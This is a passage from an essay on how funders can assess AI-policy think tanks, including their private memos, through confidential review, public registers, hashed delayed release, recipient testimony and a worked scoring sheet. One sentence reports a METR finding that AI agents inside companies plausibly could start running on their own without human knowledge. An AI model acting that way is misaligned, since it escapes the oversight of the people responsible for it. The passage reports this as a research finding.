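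The foundation could apply that requirement to its fellowship at little expense by interviewing rejected applicants, officials who ignored the fellows' advice, and managers who chose not to hire them. A ten-month evaluation would be excessive for a $2 million grant, but tracing the fellows' part in one decision might take two weeks.

### Assessing private work

Many institutes publish only part of their work. GovAI, for example, produces tailored analysis for governments and companies as well as public research. Outsiders can't correct work they never see, so a funder has to find other evidence about it.

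| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential outside review | Whether the reasoning is sound, given what the reviewer saw | Whether anyone used the work, unless the reviewer also talks to its readers |
| Public register of titles and questions | How much work exists and what it covers | Whether any of it is good |
| Delayed release | Whether the reasoning and predictions held up | Anything in time to help the original reader |
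| Testimony from recipients | Whether they read the work and what they think it changed | Whether the advice was correct |

Confidential review has a good precedent in AI safety. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information such as how the companies used them. METR then published its conclusions, including the unwelcome one that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own, on a small scale, without human knowledge. A reviewer of strategy memos could similarly publish a verdict on the reasoning without revealing who had asked for advice.

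The reviewer must be free to choose which memos to read. Suppose a think tank has written 40 memos and ten are bad. If its director picks five for review, they may include none of the bad ones, whereas five picked at random by the reviewer have a 78% chance of including at least one. Random selection works only if the reviewer has a complete list of the memos, so a register and a review are much more useful together.

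A register can also make delayed release more trustworthy. With each title, the think tank can publish a digital fingerprint, a short code that anyone can calculate from the finished file. Changing a single word would change the code, so when the memo comes out three years later, readers can confirm that nobody has revised it with hindsight. The think tank should commit in advance to releasing every memo that is no longer sensitive. Otherwise it could release only the memos that held up well and keep delaying the rest.

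Testimony is often the only direct evidence that an official used a private memo. But officials may praise a memo out of politeness, or hide the fact that outsiders influenced them. An independent interviewer will probably learn more by asking what the official had planned to do before reading the memo, and who else was giving the same advice, than by asking whether the memo was helpful. It also helps to interview a colleague who argued against the official's decision.

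### A scoring sheet

The sheet below scores two invented documents from 0 (poor) to 3 (strong), with a question mark where there is no useful evidence. The letters grade the evidence. A means anyone can check it, B means an independent person has checked it, and C means it rests only on the author's word.

The public report is a 60-page proposal for defining an AI incident. Its authors stated their confidence in each main claim and fixed a gap that a reader had found. A state legislature copied their definition into law. But the bill's sponsor had already promised a law, and two other groups had proposed similar definitions. In the first year, companies filed 40 incident reports and the regulator investigated six.

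The author of the six-page private memo sent it to one official. It argues that the office receiving incident reports needs engineers on call at weekends. A former regulator, chosen by the funder to review the memo, found the argument sound but thought one staffing estimate relied too heavily on a single conversation. The office's budget request included no engineers before the memo, and two weeks later it included eight. The official told the reviewer that nobody else had raised the problem. The office hasn't hired the engineers yet.

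| Question | Public report | Private memo |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reasoning sound? | 3 (A) | 2 (B) |
| Did anyone use it? | 3 (A) | 3 (B) |
| Did it change the decision? | 1 (A) | 3 (B) |
| Did its use improve outcomes? | 1 (A) | ? |

Far fewer people read the memo than the report, but the memo probably did more to change the decision it was written for. Without the reviewer, the memo's author could have claimed the same success, but every score would have been a C. A funder with only public evidence would have seen that the report was successful but would not have known that the memo existed.

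Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because unsound advice that changes a decision would get a higher total than unsound advice that everyone ignores, even though it does more damage. The question mark also shouldn't count as a zero, since the memo hasn't had a chance to improve outcomes yet. The funder could ask the reviewer to check in a year whether the office had hired the engineers, how it had handled weekend incidents, and whether the official still remembered the memo as the reason for the hiring. For the public report, the next step would be to check whether the six investigations had led any company to fix a problem.
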